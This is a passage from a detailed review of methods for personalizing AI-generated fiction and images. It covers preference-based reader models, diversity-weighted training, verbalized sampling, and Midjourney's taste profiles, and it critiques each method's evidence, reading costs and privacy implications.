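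Merging saves computing more than it improves the stories. Separate direct preference optimization for each simulated reader beat merging 64% of the time after 100 choices and matched it after 500. The estimated distributions also show that a few choices reveal little about a reader. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% ranges contained the true values about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 choices, but they were about as wide as ranges based on no choices.

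### What fifteen answers achieved

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with two other kinds of reader code. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder that turns a few of a reader's choices into a distribution over possible codes. The reward model takes a code drawn from this distribution as an extra input, and the two networks learn together to predict the reader's choices. The encoder produces a new reader's code without any fitting, and readers don't have to judge the same pairs.

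*PAL* scores an output by how close it is to the reader's ideal point, which suits someone who wants a moderate amount of description. In a weighted sum, more of a quality is always better or always worse, unless one of the shared functions peaks in the middle. For a new reader, PAL learns only that reader's mix of the shared prototypes. Before the reader's first answer, it can use the average of all known readers.

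| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

(The text of the paper describes these figures as a measure of how well each method predicts choices, but the caption calls them win rates.)

GPT-4o played all 84 "users", each with two traits, such as a liking for concise or humorous answers. This favors PReF, because PReF assumes that every taste combines a few shared qualities, and the researchers built these users' tastes that way.

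In a second experiment, with the simulated PRISM participants, an AI judge preferred PReF's answers to unpersonalized ones 80.2% of the time after 10 choices, compared with 61.9% for answers guided by instructions the real participants had written. Kirk and colleagues found only a marginal gain from tuning to individual real PRISM participants. They used a different tuning method, but the contrast is a reason to distrust large gains from simulated people.

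Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a small test with volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard or MIT. The main text lists 28 volunteers, but the appendix has results for 25. Each volunteer first chose the better answer in each of 15 pairs so that PReF could estimate their code. In 15 more pairs, they chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a revision of it selected to suit them. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

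The shared functions still came from the 84 simulated users, so it is encouraging that they helped real people at all. However, no volunteer saw a revision selected for somebody else, so some of the 67% may come from revisions that most people would have liked better. A comparison with revisions selected for the average code would have settled this.

### Written profiles and real users

A code can also be a piece of text. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds this text from each user's past choices, usually between 5 and 15. An AI model suggests reasons for those choices, keeps the reasoning that best predicts other choices by the same user, and condenses it into a profile. It then adds the most informative past choices as examples. Users can read and correct a profile, unlike a list of numbers.

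The researchers tested this on choices by about 850 real users of Arena and PRISM, keeping only pairs on which several AI judges disagreed. On the Arena data, the largest model predicted 56.7% of choices with no information about the user and 62.0% with the examples. Adding the profile to the examples did not change this, and the profile alone lowered accuracy to 53.7%. Profiles were more useful to the smaller models. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional choice.

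A pooled reward model trained on other people's votes from the same site reached 71.5%. Adding the profiles and examples raised this to 72.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Variational preference learning and PAL did worse than the pooled model in every test. The pooled model had far more data, but it would have the same advantage in a real service, which always has more votes from its other users than from a newcomer.

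These results, like LiteraryTaste's, support starting from general taste. PReF pulls each new code toward zero, which represents a reader with no preferences. This may be why it needed about five answers to outperform an ordinary pooled model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes a related criticism, that such methods estimate each person's weights without using patterns among other people. A simple remedy would be to pull new codes toward the average reader's code.

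### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) tested personal models with real people. Twenty people, described in the paper as professional designers, judged the same 600 pairs of app screens made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any two designers agreed on the better screen 62% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. They differed over whether themes should be dark or light and how much information a screen should show at once.

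A personal scorer trained on 360 of a designer's own choices correctly predicted 60.2% of that designer's remaining choices. A pooled scorer trained on all the designers' 7,200 choices predicted 57.5%. The lead is small, and every designer was tested on the same 120 pairs, so averaging across designers would not remove the effect of a lucky selection of pairs. When the scorers also had to predict how strong each preference was, the pooled scorer did better, at 41.2% against 34.4%.

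Both scorers were far from fully learning the taste that readers share. The published figures imply that an individual's choice matched the majority's about 70% of the time, so a pooled scorer that always predicted the majority's choice would have beaten the personal scorers by about ten percentage points.

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), the same researchers built a method that starts from shared taste. They reused the 12,000 judgments but described the participants differently, as ranging from students who had taken an introductory design course to people with design-related jobs. The method represents a newcomer as a weighted mixture of earlier participants. The weights start equal, and each answer the newcomer gives increases the weight of the participants who would have answered the same way. To compare two new screens, the system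 finds 100 similar pairs and takes a weighted vote on them.

This method predicted 61.1% of a newcomer's choices before they had answered any questions, about as many as the personal scorers predicted with 360 answers. The two papers' figures are not exactly comparable, since the same untrained scorer got 55.1% in the first and 56.5% in the second. Answers to eight questions, chosen to show which earlier participants the newcomer most resembled, raised the accuracy to 62.1%.

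In a live test with 12 new users, the system selected one of 16 screens for each request, and its selections won 60% of their comparisons. Selections by an AI judge that relied on the user's written description won 51%. The test did not include a version of the system without the eight answers, so it could not measure how much they contributed. The gain of about one point in the earlier test suggests that the system's success came mostly from modeling general taste.

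### The price in reading time

The participants needed 15 to 24 seconds for each pair of screens, so eight questions took two or three minutes. Comparing prose takes much longer. The times in the table are based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute and leave out the time spent deciding.

| Pairs | 150-word passages | 2,000-word stories |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 15 | 18 minutes | 4 hours |
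| 40 | 48 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours | 26 hours 40 minutes |

If PReF's figures for chatbot answers held for fiction, comparing 15 well-chosen pairs instead of 40 random ones would save a reader half an hour with passages and nearly seven hours with stories. But 15 pairs may be too few, because LiteraryTaste's personal models were still improving at 90. Reading 15 pairs of 90,000-word novels would take 180 hours.

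Ranking stories would take less reading than comparing separate pairs. A reader who ranks six 2,000-word stories supplies comparisons for all 15 possible pairs after 48 minutes of reading instead of four hours. But these comparisons overlap, because six stories can differ from one another in at most five independent directions, which is too few to determine a code with eight weights. The service also has to pick all six stories in advance, so it can't use earlier answers to choose later ones.

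Readers would enjoy some of the reading. But the most informative pairs of stories tend to differ strongly in some quality, so a reader will often dislike one of the two.

### Cheaper signals

A service could instead learn from things readers do anyway. If a user rewrites a paragraph, the old and new versions form a pair in which the new one is preferred, and nobody has to read anything extra. But an edit usually corrects details of a draft and gives little evidence of whether the user wanted that kind of story. Edits also come only from people willing to do the work. Ryan and colleagues count the effort of supplying texts and edits as a drawback of methods that depend on them.

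Abandoning a draft takes no extra effort from users, but they may do it because the story was dull, because the phone rang, or because they had already got the idea they needed. It also gives the service only a rejected story, with no preferred one to compare it with.

Books that a reader already loves contain far more information about plot and structure. Naming five of them takes a minute, and Peng and colleagues point out that YouTube Music similarly starts by asking for five favorite artists. But a list of favorites doesn't include books the reader rejected, and people can only name books they have come across. The scorer would also have to judge whole novels, though it may have learned from much shorter texts.

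All these signals show the service what someone chose but not why, a problem Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. A reader who loves a long, sad novel about a family may love it for its prose. A choice between two stories that differ in only one respect would show which quality mattered, but a favorite book differs from other books in almost every way. Halpern and colleagues suggest response times as a clue to how strong a preference is, but these would be hard to interpret when most of the time goes into reading.

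### Readers unlike anyone in the training set

PReF is least able to fit a reader whose taste the shared functions don't measure. Suppose a reader loves stories told through letters, and none of the functions measures that form. The reader's choices will seem almost unrelated to the functions' scores, so the estimated weights will stay near zero. Asking the reader more questions won't help, because no combination of weights can express the preference.

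PReF's measure of uncertainty would not reveal the problem. H grows with every question, whether or not the answers fit the model. It grows fastest when p is close to one half, where p(1 − p) is largest, so the apparent uncertainty can shrink fastest for a reader the model cannot represent. Predicting held-back answers is a better check, but with 15 of them the standard error is about 13 percentage points, too large to distinguish 65% accuracy from guessing.

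SVD keeps the patterns that explain the most variation across all readers, so rare tastes are likely to be missing, as they are from a small calibrated set. Shenfeld and colleagues found little average benefit from using more than six functions on the PRISM data, but a seventh could still have mattered a great deal to a few people. In their volunteer study, some participants chose the personalized answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. The researchers suggest that their small set of qualities may have contained nothing that would please the indifferent participants more than the original answer.

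PAL, the mixture of earlier participants, and Bayesian pairwise merging limit the codes further by requiring weights that are not negative and add up to one. They can therefore represent a new reader's taste as a blend of known tastes, but not as the opposite of one. In the story tests by Shen and colleagues, a rival method that allowed negative weights beat merging about two thirds of the time, although it also blended the model copies differently.

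A developer can make the shared functions broader by collecting votes from more unusual readers, but must then decide whom to ask. PReF chooses questions for one reader at a time, whereas the method Ding and colleagues proposed in October 2026 divides a limited number of questions among many people. They prove that a developer who maximizes average accuracy may leave one group with very poor predictions, even when the same number of questions could have met every group's minimum needs. Their method therefore gives extra weight to people whose choices AI models predict badly.

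The method's weakness is that it finds those people by estimating one model's error from the average guess of several others. If the first model gives a reader a 90% chance of preferring S and the others average 50%, the estimated squared error is 0.41, so the question is a high priority. If the others also give 90%, the estimate is only 0.09. But if they all give 90% for a reader whose taste is so unusual that the true chance is 10%, the actual expected error is 0.73, and the method would pass over the person it has misjudged most. Tests on synthetic preferences can't show how often this happens with real readers, but a developer could find out by setting aside some questions for people picked at random.

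## Diversity-weighted training: one model that keeps its variety

Learning a reader's code takes the reader's time and can fail for someone with a rare taste. Instead of modeling each reader, a developer can have the generator write several different stories for each request and let the reader pick one. This works only if the generator can still write different stories, and preference tuning usually weakens that ability.

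### What a choice is worth

In the three-story example, choosing between P and Q gives a mean value of 0.95, compared with 0.55 for S alone. This assumes that the reader always gets one of each, but a generator that writes its drafts independently will sometimes write P twice. The table shows the mean value when readers take the best draft in a batch.

| What the generator writes | 1 draft | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
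|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly S (pooled score, β = 0.05) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| P and Q, half the time each | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| S, P and Q, a third of the time each | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Of the three generators, the one tuned on the pooled score is the best for a reader who gets a single story but the worst for a reader who gets several, because the extra drafts are nearly all S.

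### Giving unusual winners more weight

Before leading the LiteraryTaste study, Chung and Padmakumar tried to train a model that keeps its variety. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) used stories and upvotes from r/WritingPrompts. It measured each story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt, using embeddings of meaning, style, or both.

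They then rescaled the deviations into weights, so that the least unusual story for a prompt has a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1. Suppose four stories have deviations of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting 0.3 from each and multiplying by ten gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method needs at least three stories per prompt, since two stories would always have the same deviation.

The weight, written δ, multiplies the loss for every pair that the story wins. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), −log σ(β · Δ), becomes

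Diversified DPO: −δ(winner) · log σ(β · Δ)

where Δ is again how much more tuning has raised the log-probability of the winner than that of the loser.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does without a starting model to compare against. It trains the model to imitate the winner and, at the same time, to raise the winner's odds relative to the loser's. The odds of a story are π/(1 − π), where π is the probability that the model writes it:

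ORPO: −log π(winner) − λ · log σ(log[odds(winner)/odds(loser)])

The number λ sets the strength of the comparison, and the diversified version multiplies both terms by δ(winner). Both methods use only the winners' weights, so a strange story that loses all its comparisons gains nothing from its weight.

Suppose S resembles both P and Q more than they resemble each other. S then has the lowest deviation and a weight of 0, so its wins over P don't count. If the developer sets a minimum weight of 0.1 and P has a weight of 1.5, P's 45% of the votes become 92% of the weighted total. P comes out ahead whenever its weight is more than 1.22 times that of S. The method is designed to overrule a narrow majority in this way because P is unusual, and it uses no information about who likes P.

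### Does the weighting work?

The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and had each write four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. A separate model, trained to predict upvotes, scored the stories' quality. The Llama model trained with weights for both meaning and style did best. Its stories were nearly as varied in meaning as those written by people on the forum, and its quality score was close to that of the best commercial models tested.

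For a prompt about a frightened new king, GPT-4o wrote about three anxious royals and an anxious manager. The diversified model wrote about a president, a couple sheltering from a storm, a bear prince, and a child who meets spirits while diving. The diving story seems to have little to do with the prompt, so some of the variety may come from ignoring it.

Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them.

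| Question | Diversified DPO vs GPT-4o | Diversified DPO vs ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set has the highest-quality story? | 68% vs 24% | 50% vs 34% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% vs 0% | 62% vs 26% |

The first question suits a reader who will pick one story, because it concerns the best story in the set, not the average. The comparison with GPT-4o exaggerates the effect of the weights, since training on the forum's stories made even the ordinary DPO model more varied than GPT-4o. The weighted model's lead over ordinary DPO was statistically significant for diversity but not for quality, although the judges hardly agreed about which sets were more diverse (an alpha of 0.12).

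Quality fell when the researchers kept at most four stories per prompt. With so few stories, a larger share of winners had a weight of zero. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality score but reduced variety somewhat.

A later test went much worse. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained a diversified DPO model on their own selection of the forum's stories. Only 1.7% of its stories were complete, and about 60% of its outputs contained commentary outside the story. Human judges rated its quality 1.8 out of 5. The comparison didn't include ordinary DPO, so the data or settings may have caused the poor results, rather than the diversity weighting. Even so, the original study's good result may be hard to reproduce.

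### Familiar text wins votes

So far, the main explanation for blandness has been that pooling turns disagreement into compromise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a different cause that would operate even if only one person voted. (The Zhang who led *Diverging Preferences* is someone else.) Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters do this with text, they will favor the more typical of two equally good answers. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the score as

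r(y) = true quality of y + α · log π_ref(y)

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the tuned model gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality of y / β)

With any positive α, the exponent is above 1, so common outputs become more common and rare ones rarer. Among stories of equal quality, the model is more likely to write the more typical ones.

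To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that human raters had judged equally correct and checked which answer in each pair the raters had called more helpful. They measured typicality as an answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a large untuned model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a lead of at least 0.35, larger than S's lead of 0.20 over P.

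In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, so not all of this evidence reflects human preferences.

The bias is better established than its effect on a generator. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so for a 400-token answer, an estimate of 0.57 becomes about 0.0014. At β = 0.1, the corrected exponent is 1.014, whereas inserting 0.57 directly gives 6.7. At β = 0.001, the corrected exponent is about 2.4, so the bias could still matter a great deal when the KL penalty is very weak.

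Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable, so some of the apparent bias may be a sensible preference. None of the datasets consisted of fiction, and Fein and colleagues noticed that winning stories on r/WritingPrompts often had an unexpected twist.

If typicality bias affects fiction, personalizing the reward would not remove it. Suppose an admirer of P compares two versions of P and picks the more conventional one because it reads more easily. A reward model fitted to that reader's votes will learn to score conventional versions of P higher, and the reader will get the right kind of story in an increasingly standard form. Personal models would help readers who consistently choose the stranger text, since α can be negative for them. The published estimates of α are averages, which could hide such readers. LiteraryTaste has a hundred choices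 from each reader, so researchers could use it to estimate α individually.

Training a model to imitate example answers can reduce its variety, as training on votes can. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. One version lost 62% of its variety when it learned to imitate example answers, before any preference tuning, and only another 4% during DPO. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% in the first stage and 23% during DPO. On story prompts, 16 outputs from the untuned model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 from the finished models. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, so the lost variety came with a large gain in quality. The first version's examples came from two other AI models that had already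 been tuned, and it may have inherited some of their narrowness.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no training. With verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five stories and the probability of each. This adds variety because the model tends to produce a typical set of stories rather than the single most typical story. The user can push for more variety by asking only for stories with a probability below 10%.

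When the researchers asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye," three ordinary attempts all had a woman named Elara vanish from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, the model wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an automatic measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

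| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of five | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made a clearer difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested factual questions with many right answers and found verbalized sampling no better than asking for all the answers. The method also lowered quality in smaller models and increased variety more in larger ones.

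Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore lost diversity by themselves, but the change they tested was switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a tuned model's poems had a diversity score of 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling, compared with 45.4% for the untuned model. The tuned model had evidently kept much of its variety, but not all of it.

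### Rewarding a varied batch

More recent methods reward variety within a batch of answers to the same prompt during reinforcement learning, as Krea did for images.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, add two rewards:

reward = preference reward + λ · diversity reward

Here λ sets the importance of diversity. For the first part, the algorithm divides the batch into random pairs of answers, and an AI judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. An answer that wins both times gets a positive reward, which is smaller if the answer is longer than other winners, and an answer that loses both times gets a negative one. If the two verdicts differ, the algorithm discards the pair. For the second part, it measures each answer's distance from the average embedding of a small group. The farthest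 answer gets 1 and the nearest gets 0, but if the whole group is too similar, every answer gets 0.

Each answer is compared with random partners, so its expected preference reward depends on how often it beats the rest of the batch, which is a Borda count. Comparing pairs directly therefore does not avoid the compromise. If the judge voted as the public does, S would still earn the highest preference reward, and only the diversity reward would protect P and Q.

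The researchers tested the method on role-playing with three small models. With it, the models' answers to a prompt formed about 30% more clusters of meaning than with standard reinforcement learning, but the untuned models were still the most varied. Without the pairwise judge, the reward for difference was too strong and pulled one model away from its task. Its answers formed 7.7 clusters instead of 2.3, but its score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22.

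Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, found a similar trade-off in November when they adapted the idea behind diversified DPO to reinforcement learning. Diversity rose from 12.3 to 26.0 on a 100-point scale, while quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5. They point out that answers can differ from one another and still be variations on the same familiar idea. When they also rewarded answers that differed from the original model's, diversity reached 34.0 but quality dropped to 77.3.

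Their alternative leaves the writing model unchanged and trains a second model to give it a short hint for each answer. For a story about a time traveler's arrival, one hint was to include an object that should not exist in that era, and the writing model invented an obsidian tablet threaded with glowing metal. On average, 22.8 of the 64 answers per prompt were good, distinct and unlike the original model's, compared with 7.6 for the adapted method and 16.4 for another diversity method. AI models judged all the answers, so the result doesn't show that readers would want the extra ideas.

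For short stories, the method with the best recent evidence from human judges is DivLM, by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos. They first trained a model on more fiction, then rewarded batches of ten stories for an even spread over nine genres, three styles and three tones, and for using different names. A story earned this reward only if it passed basic checks, such as following the prompt and having an ending. Human judges gave the stories 4.0 out of 5 for quality and 3.9 for diversity.

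### The reader's side of the bargain

Four 2,000-word stories take about half an hour to read. Summaries are quicker. Chung and colleagues gave their judges summaries because eight full stories would have been too much, but the judges couldn't assess variety of style from them. A reader who cares mainly about prose would have the same problem with summaries.

Readers who skim will also sometimes pick the wrong story. If they choose wrongly between P and Q a fraction x of the time, the mean value is 0.95 · (1 − x), which stays above the 0.55 for S as long as x is below about 0.42.

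The hardest drawback to measure is variety that matches nobody's taste. DivLM's categories allow 81 combinations of genre, style and tone, so ten stories cover at most 12% of them. Someone who wants a somber, dialogue-heavy mystery may get a mystery, a somber story and a dialogue-heavy story, but no story that is all three. An even spread also makes a third of the batch humorous, whether half of readers want humor or hardly any do. Two stories can have very different embeddings and still appeal to exactly the same people.

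*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that models trained to preserve diversity still converged on a few emotional arcs and types of opening, a sameness that the usual measures miss. A reader who is tired of hopeful endings could still find one in every story of a batch that scores as diverse.

A personal reward model could choose from the batch, leaving the reader less to read. If it were as accurate as LiteraryTaste's logistic regression (62.4%), its choices between P and Q would have a mean value of 0.59, only slightly above the 0.55 for S. It would probably be more accurate on P and Q because they divide readers so sharply, but for now readers who have time to read the batch are likely to choose better than the model.

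## Taste profiles in Midjourney and in writing assistants

Several commercial services already store each user's taste and apply it to their requests. Midjourney, the image company where most of the LiteraryTaste researchers work, has done this since June 2024. Its users choose between images, and the company turns their choices into a profile that influences later images. Writing assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely more on written instructions and samples of prose.

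### What fills the gaps in a prompt

A short prompt such as "a cat in a field of poppies" leaves most of the picture undecided. Midjourney used to fill the gaps according to the combined preferences and biases of the site's community, as The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains. Short prompts therefore produced pictures for the average viewer.

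With personalization on, the user's past choices determine what the prompt leaves unspecified. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said before the launch that personalization changes the model's bias and is not a style, and that explicit instructions would take priority. If the prompt asks for a pencil sketch, a profile built on oil paintings shouldn't override that request.

According to The Decoder's *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year*, Holz also said that 95% of participants in internal tests rated the personalized version significantly better than the standard one. He did not give the number of participants or any details of the test. The result is also weak evidence of personalization, because a profile might help just by counteracting the usual "Midjourney look". A better test would compare each person's own profile with somebody else's.

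Users control the strength of the profile with the stylize setting, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and defaults to 100. Each personalized prompt gets a short code. Midjourney's *Personalization*, an early help page, explains that users can apply another user's profile by adding that user's code to a prompt.

### From 200 ratings to 40

At launch, the feature required at least 200 ratings of image pairs or likes on the site. Midjourney reduced the minimum to 40 ratings in December 2024. Its *Profiles and Moodboards* said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings and would still improve at 2,000, but that users should no longer need 10,000. It gave no accuracy figures.

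The same update let users keep several profiles, for example one for each project, and build mood boards from images they upload. Like Krea's style references, a mood board lets users show what they want without describing it. Midjourney's *Moodboards* recommends boards for a broad aesthetic and the company's own style references for a more specific one.

Midjourney made personalization the default with version 7, in April 2025. Users had to unlock a profile before they could try the new model. Midjourney's *V7 Alpha* says unlocking took about five minutes, and Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model* reports that it required ranking at least 200 pairs of images, five times the minimum from December. If both figures are right, users spent about 1.5 seconds on each pair. A fiction service could hardly ask its customers to compare as many passages, because passages take longer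 to read.

In 2026 Midjourney replaced the pairs with a long page of images, where users click the ones they like. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* calls this faster and more accurate, and says it spares people the anxiety of one-on-one comparisons. One choice from twenty images can provide up to 4.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two. However, an image without a click is ambiguous, since the user may have disliked it or not noticed it while scrolling.

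Midjourney opened version 8 for testing before it had finished the model's default look, and its *V8 Alpha* encouraged users to rely on their profiles and even raise stylize to 1,000. The present version, 8.2, still accepts the general profile that a user built for version 7. *Version 8.2* promises a much better understanding of personal taste, especially for people with many ratings, and a larger and better pool of images to choose from. These are again the company's own claims, and it gives no measurements to support them.

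### How the profile might work

Midjourney has disclosed what goes into a profile and what users can do with it, but not how a user's choices change a picture. The investment research firm Sacra writes that the system trains "private sub-models" on users' preferences. Other outsiders guess that each profile is a small adapter (extra weights attached to the shared model) or a steering vector (a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in one direction).

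The last two would make it easy to share profiles, vary their strength and blend them, though users can blend profiles if they all belong to the same model. A steering vector would resemble a reader code, but it would act on the generator instead of the reward model. This doesn't prove that Midjourney uses either method.

Niji, an anime image generator that Midjourney develops with the company Spellbrush, added personalization in September 2024. niji・journey's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024) tells users to skip a pair if they dislike both pictures, and says that 200 ratings of pictures they really like are worth more than 1,000 ratings of pictures they don't.

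This advice would make little sense for a Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two pictures' scores. A choice between pictures worth −3 and −4 to a user is as informative as a choice between pictures worth 4 and 3. The advice suggests that Niji's system treats a chosen picture partly as an example to imitate. If so, a vote for the less bad of two pictures would train the system toward a picture the user dislikes.

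### Niji's two experiments

Niji's developers had tuned their default style to their own taste, so they found it hard to tell whether a profile had made the output personal or just worse. They asked participants to rank pairs of images, built a profile for each person, and used the profiles to make pictures in many categories. They then mixed the pictures and asked participants to pick their favorites.

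Many of the pictures looked "dubious" to the developer who ran the test, but the people whose profiles were used to make them picked them every time.

The design is better than it sounds because Niji's participants, unlike the volunteers who tested PReF, apparently chose from a stack that included pictures made for other people. If there were ten profiles and each person's favorite pictures came from one of them at random, three people would all choose their own only once in a thousand tries. But niji・journey doesn't give the number of participants or pictures, so the result is an anecdote. It does show how a developer who relies only on one team's taste could reject work that somebody loves.

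In the other experiment, Niji invited ten people to rate about 10,000 pairs each, and three of their taste profiles were identical. The organizer then admitted that two people hadn't turned up and that he had done the ratings three times himself. From this accident, the company concluded that a profile based on 10,000 ratings is as distinctive as a fingerprint.

Three matching profiles are stronger evidence that one man's choices were consistent than that his taste was stable. Rating 30,000 pairs at 1.5 seconds each takes twelve and a half hours, and someone doing three people's work might well adopt a simple rule, such as always choosing the brighter picture, which would produce the same profile each time. He also probably did all the ratings within a fairly short period, whereas a user may keep a profile for years.

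The comparison with a fingerprint is based on only eight people, the organizer and seven others. Telling eight people apart takes three bits, while picking one person out of a million takes about 20. The comparison is still plausible, because 10,000 ratings would need to provide only 0.002 bits each on average. A profile built from 40 ratings would need half a bit from each, which is much harder to get from careless clicks.

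### What a profile reveals

If profiles are this distinctive, they are personal data even without a name attached. A company could use them to recognize that two accounts belong to the same person, as happened unintentionally with Niji.

A profile can also reveal particular interests. When Niji's staff examined profiles that produced pictures of unusually handsome men, they found that women had made all of them. They also found that the prompt "a cat in pajamas" gave widely different pictures across profiles, and thought they could tell from the pictures how much someone liked cats. Anyone who has a user's code can type "a man" or "a woman" and see the result, so a person who shares a code to pass on a color palette may unintentionally reveal more sensitive preferences. The inferences could also be wrong, and niji・journey itself compares them to horoscopes.

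Deleting a profile may not undo the sharing, because Midjourney's mood board codes are snapshots that keep working after the owner deletes the board. This helps someone who wants to reproduce an old picture, but apparently it also lets people who already have the code keep using it.

The rating process also put users' privacy at risk, because it showed them one another's pictures and prompts. The writer Gwern Branwen could recognize individual users by the sexual themes that recurred in their pictures over several days.

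### A critic's 5,445 ratings

Branwen rated 5,445 pairs in about a week, before version 7 came out. The profile clearly made a difference and helped reduce the Midjourney look, which Branwen describes as colorful pictures with a single central figure, often a sexualized woman. But ratings after about the first 400 seemed to add very little.

Branwen blamed the choice of pairs. The site might pair a photograph of a swimsuit model with an abstract painting, and the user's choice would not show whether they disliked photographs, swimsuits or that particular painting. Many images were badly malformed or nearly identical to earlier ones, and the site kept showing types of image that Branwen had rejected many times. Branwen recommended using pairs of well-formed images that differ only in their aesthetics, and choosing pairs for which the system is unsure which image the user will prefer.

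The argument rests on a formula from information theory. If the system predicts that a user will pick image A with probability p, the answer provides

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

At p = 0.5 this is one bit, and at p = 0.95 it is about 0.29. So two hundred questions with answers that predictable provide no more information than 57 evenly balanced ones.

However, a question with an even prediction can still provide little or no information about the user. Suppose a user has one of two tastes, which the system considers equally likely. If people with one taste pick A 95% of the time and people with the other pick it 5% of the time, the overall prediction is 50%. The answer provides one bit, of which 0.71 is information about taste and 0.29 is the user's own inconsistency. If people with either taste pick A half the time, the prediction is also 50%, but the answer provides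 no information about the user. A good system has to look for pairs on which plausible tastes disagree, as PReF does.

Branwen guessed that better questions could achieve more in 50 comparisons than the existing ones did in 1,500. Nobody has tested this on Midjourney, but well-chosen questions also did better in PReF's simulations. Another user replied that a profile based on about 2,000 mostly unappealing images had captured a taste for narrative detail surprisingly well. Branwen's summary, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, calls the feature inefficient and crude but still recommends it.

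Branwen also noticed that after a long session it took effort not to pick the glossy, well-made but unoriginal image. Ratings can therefore drift toward consensus taste as the rater tires, so a longer session may make the profile less personal.

Midjourney may also use the ratings for more than learning each user's taste. Branwen suspected that it selected pairs partly for its own ranking tasks, and the company asks users to rate images to help improve its general models. A pair that helps show which of two models the public prefers may reveal little about one person's taste. Midjourney has since replaced the interface and the pool of images, so some of these complaints are probably out of date.

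### What writing assistants ask for

Writing assistants learn about their users mainly from text. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023 and memory in 2024. Anthropic gave Claude writing styles in late 2024, and Google added saved preferences to Gemini at about the same time. Sudowrite, a tool for novelists, keeps a description of the intended style with each project.

| Tool | Preferences in words | Memory | Samples |
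|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Preset personalities, custom instructions | Saved facts, past chats | Text that the user pastes or uploads |
| Claude | Preset styles, written preferences | Past chats | Uploaded writing, which Claude turns into a custom style |
| Gemini | Saved instructions, custom versions called Gems | Past chats | Files attached to a Gem |
| Sudowrite | A style description for each project | Notes on plot and characters | A passage, which the tool turns into a style description |

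These features add the user's instructions, remembered facts or style description to the prompt instead of retraining the model for each user. A profile therefore takes little compute, and the user can often read and correct it. But it works only if the model follows the description well, and any preference the description leaves out has no effect.

Tests of these methods outside the products give mixed results. Written descriptions helped somewhat with the simulated PRISM participants but hardly at all with app screens. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, expert readers disliked AI imitations based on 20 sample excerpts (more than most users would upload) but preferred those from models trained on an author's complete works. A model that fails to imitate a style from a prompt can therefore still learn it through training, although current models may follow samples better than the 2024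 models in that study.

### A writer's voice and a reader's taste

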